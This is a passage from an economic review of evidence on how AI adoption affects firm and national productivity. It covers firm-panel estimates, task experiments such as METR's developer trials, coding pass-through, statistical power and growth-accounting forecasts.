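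A 6-year window also makes the timing of the gain hard to determine. The regression compares outcomes one, two and three years after each year in which a firm has AI, regardless of when it installed the software. The three estimates (8.2, 8.0 and 9.3) therefore do not show how the gain changes after adoption, and their similarity does not mean that the gain appears immediately and lasts.

One of their checks suggests a problem with the standard errors. They gave fictitious adoption dates to randomly chosen firms that never adopted AI, then repeated the patent regressions, which should have shown no effect. Four of the eight estimates were negative and significant at the 5 per cent level, including one of 21 log points fewer patents. They find this reassuring because the fictitious adopters did not outperform other firms. The eight outcomes overlap, so all four significant estimates may come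 from one unlucky draw of firms. But such a draw should be rare, and it is at least as likely that the standard errors are too small. Repeating the check a few hundred times, with TFP as the outcome, would show which explanation is right.

The treatment of research spending, by contrast, lowers the estimated gain. Adopters raised this spending by 0.6 per cent of their assets, and accounts treat it as a current cost, which lowers value added immediately. If a firm's value added is 30 per cent of its assets, this lowers measured TFP by up to 2 points. Counting the research as investment would make the estimated gain larger.

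Acharya and colleagues also used an instrument based on whether a firm was already hiring science and engineering graduates in 2010 from universities that were strong in AI. This raises the estimate to 69 log points, a doubling of TFP. The standard error is 35 points, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a near quadrupling.

### Sales growth is not productivity growth

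Barwick and colleagues studied an AI system that the platform built into software its sellers already used. The system writes product listings, generates images, suggests suppliers and helps with customer service. The researchers matched adopters to similar sellers and found that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6 per cent, almost entirely because the number of orders rose by 47 per cent.

A shop that ships 47 per cent more orders also has to buy about 47 per cent more merchandise, so most of this growth in orders is not a rise in TFP. Barwick and colleagues find that adopters spent less staff time per order, which is a gain in efficiency, but they do not estimate a production function.

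The effect on sales is surprisingly large for a service that costs RMB 99 (about $14) a month. For a shop with monthly sales of RMB 20,000 and a profit margin of 10 per cent, sales growth of 51.6 per cent would add about RMB 1,030 to monthly profit, about ten times the fee. Sellers who don't subscribe may not know how good the deal is. Many subscribers may also have been planning to expand already, which matching on past records would not reveal.

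Randomised trials gave smaller effects. Fang, Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested generative AI tools on millions of users and products at a cross-border retail platform, and sales rose by between 0 and 16.3 per cent depending on the tool. The two results could both be right, because a seller in the first study got a package of tools. Three tools that each raised sales by 15 per cent would together raise them by 52 per cent, but several tools would have to perform nearly as well as the best one in the trials.

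An older study of American firms has the same limitation. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) measured AI investment by the share of employees with AI skills, with data up to 2018. According to *Adoption of AI by Firms*, a review by Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), a share one standard deviation higher was associated with 18 to 22 per cent higher sales, employment and market value. If sales rose by 22 per cent and employment by 18, sales per worker rose by only 3 per cent, so the firms grew without becoming much more productive. This agrees with the later finding of Babina and colleagues that AI staff had no link to TFP before 2018.

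### Ireland and the rest of Europe

In *Artificial Intelligence and Firm-Level Productivity*, Siedschlag and Duran (2025) used Irish data from 2013 to 2024, including two years of generative AI. They matched adopters to similar firms and estimated the productivity gap for each year after adoption. On average, the gains were small, slow to arrive and short-lived.

A gain can fade because the firm abandoned the tool or because other firms caught up, for instance when their staff started using chatbots without telling anyone. In the second case AI still raises productivity, but the comparison between firms no longer shows it.

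Siedschlag and Duran found larger and more persistent gains among firms that use AI for marketing, administration or computer security, and among those that automate workflows. These differences are plausible but need confirmation from other countries. A researcher who tests eight kinds of AI separately has about a one in three chance of finding at least one significant effect even if none of them has any effect. A gain from AI in marketing may come from higher demand or prices rather than efficiency.

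The 2025 review by Czarnitzki and colleagues collects other results from Europe and beyond. Across OECD countries, firms that use AI have 4 to 15 per cent higher sales per employee, but the gap shrinks once researchers control for other digital technology. In France, AI users were more productive mainly if they had developed their own AI. Estimates based on AI patents in France, Germany, Italy and Britain range from 2.1 to 17 per cent depending on the specification, and apply to firms that invent AI, a small and unusual group. An early study with the European Investment Bank's survey found that firms using AI or big data had higher labour productivity, but the survey question did not separate the two.

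### What executives report

Surveys of executives ask managers what AI has done for their firm instead of estimating a production function, and they are subject to different errors. Managers see things that accounts miss, but they cannot observe what would have happened without AI.

About nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. This is hard to reconcile with average gains of 8 per cent among users. Since 69 per cent of the firms use AI, at most about one user in seven noticed any effect. If the other users gained nothing, those who noticed an effect would need to have gained more than 50 per cent on average. A manager could easily miss a gain of 1 per cent, which is smaller than the usual swings in a firm's sales. The executives themselves use AI for an average of 1.5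 hours a week, so even saving an hour for every hour of use would free less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent, raise output by 0.8 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The output and employment forecasts imply that output per worker would rise by 1.5 per cent, so by "productivity" the executives seem to mean output per worker, not TFP. Employees expect AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. If they are right about employment and the executives are right about output, output per worker would rise by only 0.3 per cent.

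American executives in another survey were more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, report that adoption is widespread but shallow, and that executives already see gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. Measured productivity gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive. Executives may be too optimistic, or they may be counting time that staff have saved but not yet turned into extra sales. According to Baslandze and colleagues, the gains come mainly through innovation and demand rather than lower costs, so some of the measured gains may reflect higher prices. They find little capital deepening, because most adopters rent their AI from other companies.

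The *AI Survey Appendix* to that survey compares executives' year-ahead forecasts, including those for sales and price growth, with what the same firms later reported. This is a sensible check on whether managers know their own business, but it is weaker evidence about their AI forecasts, since most have forecast sales for years and have hardly any experience forecasting AI's effects.

### Why the estimates differ

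The type of AI explains less of the spread than one might expect. Estimates for tools that predate ChatGPT range from the small loss at American manufacturers to the 8.5-point gain at American firms with patents. The best evidence that newer AI raises productivity more comes from Babina and colleagues, who applied one method to two periods and found gains only after 2018. But more than half of their later period came before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot fully explain the difference.

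The firms using AI have changed as well as the tools. In the 2018 German data, 7 per cent of firms used AI. In the 2025 survey analysed in Czarnitzki and colleagues' review, 39 per cent did (1,955 of 4,972), and 88 per cent of those used generative AI. The German estimate therefore describes a small group of early adopters, whose results may not apply to a firm that bought chatbot subscriptions last year. None of these TFP estimates uses accounts later than 2024, so they provide almost no evidence about the AI agents that many firms have adopted since.

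The evidence on firm size conflicts. Czarnitzki and colleagues conclude in their review that larger firms gain more, while Barwick and colleagues find the largest proportional gains among the smallest sellers. Both could be right if what matters is who pays the fixed costs. A firm that has to collect data, hire engineers and redesign its work needs a large output to spread the cost over, but a shop that gets finished tools from a platform does not. So far, the evidence for the second half of this explanation comes from only one platform. Acharya and colleagues found no clear difference by size in the effect on patents.

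Productivity also doesn't follow a consistent pattern in the years after adoption. American plants lost productivity at first and early adopters later grew faster, Irish adopters gained late and briefly, and American firms with patents gained soon after installing AI. The evidence for the dip and recovery predicted by the productivity J-curve therefore comes mainly from the American manufacturing data. Firms in these studies also adopted different things, so of two firms that adopted AI in the same year, one may have rebuilt a factory around machine vision and the other may have bought a single software licence.

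Method matters most in judging these estimates, and the instrument is its most important part. In all four studies below, using an instrument makes the estimate many times larger but does not change its sign.

| Study | Without instrument | With instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Czarnitzki and colleagues, German firms | +5.7 log points | +123 log points |
| Acharya and colleagues, US firms with patents | +9.3 log points | +69 log points |
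| McElheran and colleagues, US plants | −1.3 log points | −59 log points |
| Zeng and colleagues, Chinese listed firms | −1.4 per cent | About −33 per cent |

As with the American plants, noise in the AI measure cannot explain much of the increase. Noise would have to make up 95 per cent of the variation in reported AI use to shrink 123 points to 5.7. The more likely cause is again that each instrument shifts AI adoption only slightly, which magnifies the bias from any direct link between the instrument and productivity. The estimates without instruments are also biased, but they are a better guide to the size of the effect.

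Some results hold up across designs. Adopters' raw productivity lead shrinks when researchers account for size, industry and other technology, as it did for the German firms, the OECD firms and the American plants. Average gains are also modest in most studies without an instrument, with American firms with patents as the main exception. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which may explain the modest gains.

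If the true effect is as small as executives expect, most of these studies could not have detected it reliably. The effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the 5 per cent significance level. That is 8 points for the German cross-section and about 5 for the American firms with patents. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the German estimate, with a standard error of 2.9, could be significant only if it were at least four times too large, at 5.7 points, which is the estimate Czarnitzki and colleagues reported. This does not prove that they were lucky, but journals and readers tend to favour significant results, so published estimates from samples of this size will be too large on average.

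Reliably detecting an effect of 1.4 points takes a standard error of about 0.5. A comparison of levels like the German one would need around 14,000 AI users to reach that, instead of 409. Comparing changes needs fewer AI users, since the German estimate for one year's growth already has a standard error of 0.7, but noise in the AI measure distorts the estimate more. Official business surveys now reach enough AI users for either approach, but statistical offices would have to let researchers link the answers to several years of accounts.

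## Checking a firm-level estimate against task experiments

A few facts about the firm are enough to convert a task experiment's result into a rough TFP figure. A published firm-level estimate far from that figure needs explaining.

### What the experiments found

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used the staggered rollout of an AI assistant at a business software company to compare 5,172 customer-support agents with and without it. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour. Less skilled agents gained 30 per cent, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also found signs that AI can disrupt the routines of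 top performers. A firm staffed mostly by veterans should therefore expect a gain much smaller than 15 per cent.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) pooled trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The firms gave a random subset of 4,867 software developers an assistant that completes code as they type. Its users finished 26 per cent more tasks, with a standard error of 10 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. The code also became less reliable, as the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points, according to Imas's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, updated in March 2026.

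METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had sped them up by 20 per cent. This is a reason to be cautious about executives' reports of AI's effect on their firms.

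METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include a 9 per cent slowdown. METR thinks the true gain is larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation. Selection is therefore a problem in this randomised trial too, because random assignment ensures a fair comparison only between the tasks that developers submit.

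One way round the problem is to randomise which AI people use. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot, every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using its older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot doesn't show how either group compares with people without AI, but it shows how quickly a figure from one generation of models goes out of date. AI developers probably use the newest models more intensively than anyone, but they publish little about the results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that was most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

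The most convenient single number comes from *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025), which pools 1,161 estimates from 41 studies, mostly randomised and mostly of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot. The average gain is 17 per cent on the tasks where people use AI. Noisier studies in the sample tend to report larger gains, which suggests that some disappointing results went unpublished. Coupé and Wu correct for this in two ways. If the exaggeration in reported gains grows in proportion to a study's standard error, the average gain is 7.4 per cent. If it grows with the square of the standard error, the average is 16.7 per cent, the same as with no correction. They prefer the second correction, as is customary once the first has found an effect above zero. But the first fits the estimates better by the criterion they use to choose between their other models, so 7 per cent seems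 at least as defensible as 17.

### Where the extra work gets stuck

When a developer writes 25% more code, her employer ends up with less than 25% more to sell. Economists call the fraction of extra work that becomes finished output the pass-through.

Chen and Stratton have the best evidence from inside firms on whether gains in coding lead to more finished products, because their records run from the first line of code to the finished product. After a firm adopted AI agents, its developers added 30 per cent more lines of code and submitted 23 per cent more pull requests, which are batches of changes that a colleague has to review. The increases with older assistants were 12 and 5 per cent, and neither was statistically significant. Firms also completed and put into use slightly more pieces of work after adoption, and finished slightly more whole projects, but neither increase was statistically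 significant. The estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent. To check whether each piece of work had become bigger, Chen and Stratton predicted how long it would take an engineer, and found no change.

The firm-level estimate of 12 per cent is about half the 23 per cent rise in pull requests, and a pass-through of one half is at the top of the plausible range.

Longer reviews account for much of the loss. Suppose a team spends 24 hours a week on code changes, each of which takes 1.6 hours to write and 0.8 hours to review, so it finishes ten. AI then cuts the writing time by a quarter, to 1.2 hours. If review time stayed the same, the team would finish 24 / 2.0 = 12 changes, or 20 per cent more. But if reviewers need a quarter more time to check code they trust less, each change takes 2.2 hours and the team finishes 10.9, or 9 per cent more, which is less than half the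 gain it would have had.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even steeper loss among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-adopters use AI privately. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of output without AI.

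| | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Saved changes ("commits") | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Released versions | 1.1 | 1.3 |

These developers chose to adopt AI, and public projects may differ from a company's own software. Still, releases rose 30 per cent after commits rose 180 per cent, a pass-through of about a sixth. Even releases may overstate what customers get. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in online stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps did not rise.

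Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 1 in a Cobb-Douglas function and 0 for inputs that firms need in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. They estimate 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it. With equal weights on code and review, that gives

output = (½ · code⁻³ + ½ · review⁻³)^(−1/3)

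If code and review both start at 1 and review stays fixed, 15 per cent more code raises output by 6.5 per cent, a pass-through of 0.43. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by at most 26 per cent. A pass-through of one half is therefore reasonable for small gains but too high for large ones. As better AI makes coding faster, a smaller fraction of the gain reaches the customer until AI can also do the reviewing.

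Outside software, researchers have less detailed records. Imas summarises a study by Humlum and Vestergaard of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet two years after ChatGPT's release, Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on earnings or recorded hours. An hour saved raises TFP only if the firm pays for fewer hours or gets more output. The Danish firms did not, on average, pay for fewer hours. It isn't known from this study whether they got more output, because it covers wages and hours but not sales.

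### From a task gain to a firm's TFP

Five numbers convert an experimental result into a firm-level one:

TFP gain = gain per hour × share of hours affected × take-up × labour elasticity × pass-through

The share of hours affected is the fraction of the firm's working time spent on tasks the AI helps with, and take-up is the fraction of that time in which staff use it. Suppose AI raises output per hour by 15 per cent on tasks that fill 25 per cent of working hours, and staff use it for 40 per cent of those hours. The firm then has the equivalent of 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.5 per cent more labour. With a labour elasticity of 0.7 and a pass-through of one half, TFP rises by 1.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.5 per cent.

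In the table, the gains per hour come from the studies above. The other entries are illustrative.

| | Gain per hour | Share of hours | Take-up | Labour elasticity | Pass-through | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adopter | 15% | 25% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Typical adopter, Coupé and Wu's lower average | 7.4% | 25% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Software company | 26% | 40% | 60% | 0.7 | 0.25 | 1.1% |
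| Call centre | 15% | 80% | 100% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.6% |

The adopter in the running example had a TFP gap of 3.2 points. Even if its staff used AI for every suitable hour and all the extra work became output, the gain would be only 0.15 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 2.6 per cent. Faster work on a quarter of its hours therefore cannot explain the whole gap unless AI speeds up its staff by more than 15 per cent. The rest could come from a head start, higher prices, new products or unmeasured investment in reorganisation. An estimate above the 2.6 per cent ceiling may still be right, but it must include something that the task experiments did not measure.

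The arithmetic is easy to get wrong in a few places.

- *Take-up.* The 26 per cent for developers is the gain among those who used the assistant. The 15 per cent for support agents is the average for everyone with access, including those who ignored the suggestions. For the support agents, take-up should mean the share of staff who get the tool, or the researcher discounts the gain twice.
- *Time and output.* A task that takes 18 per cent less time allows 22 per cent more tasks per hour, and one that takes half the time allows 100 per cent more.
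- *Large gains.* If AI triples output per hour on a quarter of the work, the product of the two numbers is 200% × 25% = 50 per cent. But the other three-quarters of the work takes as long as before. If the firm needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, it saves a sixth of its hours and can produce 20 per cent more.
- *Tasks nobody would have done.* METR (2026) estimated from the logs of seven of its technical staff that AI cut the time for the tasks they gave it by a factor of between 1.5 and 13, and treats this as a soft upper bound on the true gain. A researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard may save days on something she would never have built by hand. For this reason METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and not only how much faster they worked.
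- *The bill.* If value added is $100,000 per worker, a gain of 0.525 per cent is worth $525 per worker. Licences at $30 a month for 40 per cent of the staff cost $144 per worker, which takes away more than a quarter of it.

The share of hours is the hardest of the five to find, though some employers can get it from their own records. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba sorted customers' chats by whether its AI agent could handle them. The 647 workers in the trial dealt with 680,676 chats in August 2024. Workers with the agent supervised it on eligible chats and answered the rest themselves. Even there, the share of eligible chats is not the share of hours saved, because supervising takes time too.

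### What a firm panel can detect

Suppose the standard deviation of TFP growth across firms is 20 per cent, and a researcher compares 2,000 adopters with 2,000 other firms. The standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2 / 2,000) = 0.63 points. As in the previous section, she can reliably detect an effect about 2.8 times as large as the standard error, which here is 1.8 per cent. The typical adopter's gain is 0.525 per cent before rounding. To detect that, she needs

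2 × (2.8 × 20 / 0.525)² ≈ 23,000

firms in each group.

With 2,000 in each, she would find a significant effect only about one time in eight, and, as with the German estimate, any significant gain she found would be more than twice its true size. If she estimated exactly zero, her confidence interval would run from −1.2 to +1.2 per cent, with 0.5 well inside it. A null result from a panel of this size therefore does not contradict the experiments.

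The 20 per cent standard deviation is a round number, and less noisy data would reduce the number of firms needed. The German comparison of one-year changes has a standard error of 0.7 points with 409 AI users, which suggests a standard deviation closer to 14 per cent. In that case, about 11,000 firms per group would be enough. Errors in recording AI use increase the number needed. If a broad survey question shrinks the measured gap from 3.2 points to 1.8, as in the earlier example, the researcher needs about three times as many firms.

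She would learn more by choosing firms for which the experiments imply a large effect. The call centre in the table should gain 8.6 per cent, which she could detect with only about 85 firms in each group, even with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. If call centres that adopted AI showed no gain, that would be evidence against the experiments or the assumption that a call centre can turn nearly all of its extra capacity into output. Surveying builders and restaurants along with call centres would dilute this effect, the only one the survey could have detected.

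### Experiments that reach the firm's accounts

A researcher can avoid some of this conversion by randomising the use of AI and recording sales. Fang and colleagues ran seven randomised trials on the retail platform mentioned in the previous section between September 2023 and June 2024. They randomly selected which customers, or in one trial which products, got a service that used generative AI. Five of the trials recorded sales.

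| AI tool | What the control group got | Change in sales | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | +16.3% | Yes |
| Search that interprets foreign-language queries | Basic translation | +2.9% | Yes |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, or none | +2.1% | Yes |
| Push messages | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6% | No |
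| Titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | −4.5% | No |

Random assignment and very large samples (4.8 million customers for the product descriptions) let Fang and colleagues detect effects of 2 per cent, which a panel of 4,000 firms can barely detect. Prices were the same for both groups, so higher prices cannot explain the gains, as they can in company accounts. Because staffing was also the same, with trivial exceptions, Fang and colleagues argued that a 16.3 per cent rise in sales is a rise in TFP of about the same size. They have since changed the paper's title from *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* to the safer *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*.

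Their production function contains only capital and labour, but the platform, like the small Chinese sellers in the previous section, needed more goods to make more sales. If merchandise and postage cost 80 per cent of sales, and sales and these costs both rise by 16.3 per cent, the gain in gross-output TFP is 16.3 − 0.8 × 16.3, or about 3 per cent. Value added rises by 16.3 per cent, but packers also had more parcels to handle, so value-added TFP rises by less if their hours increased. The experiment compares customers, so it cannot measure how many of the packers' hours went to each group.

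The chatbot's 16.3 per cent gain also depends heavily on what it is compared with, because customers in the control group received no help. In a further trial, the chatbot did about as well as human agents, so much of the gain comes from having customers' questions answered, whether by a chatbot or a person. Customers spent 11.5 per cent more when human agents worked with the chatbot than when human agents worked alone, though that difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

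Fang and colleagues leave out computing costs because these costs are small relative to the platform's other expenses, but the better comparison is with the gain. The chatbot raised sales by 27 cents per customer, which is about 5 cents at a 20 per cent margin. A chat that costs 1 cent to run uses up a fifth of that. Product descriptions added 1 cent of sales per customer, or a fifth of a cent of margin, but the platform can spread the cost of a description by writing it once and showing it to thousands of people.

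The effect on the whole platform is much smaller than 16.3 per cent because few customers ask a question before buying. Fang and colleagues put the combined gain from the four tools with positive estimates at about $5 per customer per year, which they equate to between 5.5 and 6 per cent of the growth in revenue per user across global e-commerce from 2023 to 2024. Because this is a share of growth, the gain would be about 0.6 per cent of revenue if revenue per user grew by 10 per cent. That is about the same as the TFP gain of the typical adopter above.

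### Randomising whole firms

A trial that assigns AI to customers or workers leaves the rest of the firm unchanged, so differences in outcomes can be attributed to AI. But it misses the gains from reorganising the firm around AI or launching products that were previously too expensive to make. Measuring those gains requires randomising whole firms.

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a randomised experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received technical training, access to leading AI models and credits for using them. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had rebuilt their production around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The start-ups that studied the cases found 44 per cent more uses for AI, completed 12 per cent more tasks and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. Their demand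 for labour did not change, and their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 per cent.

Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it, not what AI itself adds. That knowledge is a form of intangible capital. The trial used random assignment, which no study of company accounts has managed. If the result holds more widely, two firms with identical AI subscriptions can differ greatly in productivity for a reason that no AI adoption variable would record.

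The 1.9 is still a poor guide to TFP at an ordinary firm. The revenue gains were largest at the 90th percentile and above, so they may depend on a few dozen companies. Investment demand measures what a start-up wants to raise, not the capital it uses, and the figures do not include purchases of goods and services. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that one start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. A production function in logs cannot include that firm because its starting revenue was zero. Before its first sale, its staff were presumably building the product, which is investment.

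An earlier trial with small businesses found a much smaller average effect. Imas describes how researchers gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After five months, the assistant had no significant effect on average revenue or profit. Entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained about 15 per cent, and those who had been struggling lost 8 to 10 per cent. If the firms that choose to buy AI are the ones already doing well, an estimate from a firm panel will reflect their gains and overstate what other firms could expect.

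A trial that randomises whole firms can still be too noisy to detect small effects. If TFP growth at 515 established firms had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, a trial that treated half of them could detect only effects of 4.9 per cent or more. A large company could detect smaller effects by randomising its sites. For example, a retailer with 400 branches could introduce AI in a randomly chosen 200 of them first. If growth in value added per branch had a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the retailer could detect a gain of 1.4 per cent. Its accounts would supply each branch's labour and purchases, so researchers would not need to guess the pass-through, and managers would have time to rearrange the work. The comparison would still miss the effect of any change that head office made in every branch at once.

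## Checking a firm-level estimate against growth accounting

A retailer that randomises AI across its branches learns how AI affects its own sales and costs, but some of the extra sales may come from competitors outside the trial. National accounts include both the retailer and its competitors, so they offer a rough check on firm-level estimates. If AI has raised adopters' productivity as much as a study reports, and adopters make up a large part of the economy, national productivity should have risen too.

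### Splitting an economy's growth

Growth accounting applies a production function to the whole economy:

output growth = labour's share × labour growth + capital's share × capital growth + TFP growth

Statisticians use each input's share of total cost as its elasticity. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), output in the American private non-farm business sector grew by 2.6 per cent in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7 per cent, and labour, adjusted for workers' age, education and sex, by 1.1 per cent. Capital's share of cost is roughly 0.4, so the inputs account for 0.4 × 2.7 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.7 points of the growth. TFP growth is the remainder, 0.8 per cent on unrounded figures.

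*AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes between two ways AI can raise output, as an additional kind of capital or by getting more from the same inputs. Whether firms own or rent their computing distorts comparisons between firms, but it matters much less in national growth accounting. Statisticians count rented servers in the cloud provider's capital stock, as long as the servers are in the same country as the firms renting them.

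The TFP remainder does not show how much of the growth came from AI. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it includes technological change, efficiency improvements, returns to scale and the reallocation of resources. Economists who want a figure for AI have to build it from estimates for tasks or firms, and they need a rule for combining those estimates.

### Hulten's theorem

The usual rule is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an economy with competitive markets, a small productivity gain at one firm raises aggregate TFP by

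the firm's gain × (the firm's sales / GDP)

Suppose the adopter in the running example has sales equal to 2 per cent of GDP and spends half its sales revenue on intermediate inputs. Its TFP gap of 3.2 points in value added is equivalent to 1.6 points in gross output, so if AI caused the whole gap, aggregate TFP would rise by 1.6 × 0.02 = 0.032 per cent. Multiplying the value-added gain by the firm's share of GDP, which is 1 per cent, gives the same answer. A researcher who multiplies the value-added gain by the sales weight gets double the correct figure.

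The theorem is surprising because it leaves out what happens to the workers and machines that the gain frees up. In a competitive economy the last worker adds the same value at every firm, so for small changes, where those workers and machines go doesn't affect total output. It does when the gains or markups are large.

### One formula, very different forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied this reasoning to tasks instead of firms:

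TFP gain = share of GDP from exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of cost

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* gives both sets of inputs, along with three scenarios from a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues that uses slightly different definitions.

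| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek, modest | Korinek, substantial | Korinek, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 30 log points | 45 log points | 80 log points |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
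| Years | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Acemoglu's forecast is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, and Aghion and Bunel's is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068. No single input explains the tenfold gap. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is 3 times as high as Acemoglu's, their share of tasks worth automating 2.2 times and their cost saving 1.5 times, and the differences multiply. (Multiplying the inputs for the Korinek scenarios gives 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 per cent, and the full model gives slightly less.)

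Acemoglu's first two inputs imply that AI takes over tasks worth 4.6 per cent of GDP within ten years. That looks too low, because the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed already use AI for almost 4 per cent of the working week, and tasks usually take less time with AI. Aghion and Bunel's figure of 30 per cent would require far heavier use than any survey has found so far, but it is a forecast for the mid-2030s.

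Both forecasts appear to overestimate cost savings. Workers produced 17 per cent more per hour in Coupé and Wu's average of the task experiments, which means they spent about 15 per cent less time per task. With that saving, Acemoglu's forecast falls to 0.4 per cent and Aghion and Bunel's to 2.5 per cent, or about 0.25 points a year. But most of those experiments used older tools. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) similarly objects that Acemoglu's figure assumes the capabilities of a particular generation of AI and leaves out later improvements.

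The formula also leaves out how much of the gain from faster work reaches finished output. This omission is easier to defend over ten years than in a firm's first year with AI, because a software company, for example, can eventually move people from writing code to reviewing it.

Aghion and Bunel also tried a method that needs no task data, comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. On that basis, they expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Syverson's range for past booms of this kind is 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two. But economists choose the comparison cases after seeing the results, so the method would leave out a technology that had promised a great deal and added only 0.1 points a year.

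Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, forecast gains for each of 65 American industries and combine them. They find that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to TFP growth, with the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services. They also consider the Baumol effect, in which AI makes some services cheaper and people spend a larger share of their money on things that AI hardly improves, such as haircuts, which lowers the average gain. If half the economy gains 20 log points and the other half nothing, the simple weighted average is 10. If people buy the two kinds of output in fixed proportions, the gain is 9.5. The effect matters only when the gains are much larger than that.

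Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI*, aim to estimate AI's effect through software engineering alone, where the evidence on tasks is richest. Hulten's theorem gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If developers' pay is 1 per cent of GDP and AI lets all of them release 30 per cent more software, as Demirer and colleagues found for developers on GitHub, the gain is 0.3 per cent of GDP, or 0.1 percentage points a year if it is spread over three years. The total could be much larger if better software also makes research faster or leads to new products, which this calculation leaves out.

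### What the national figures show

The table shows average annual growth, in per cent, for the US private nonfarm business sector. The data come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of March 2026.

| | Output per hour | Capital per hour | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
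| 2025 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

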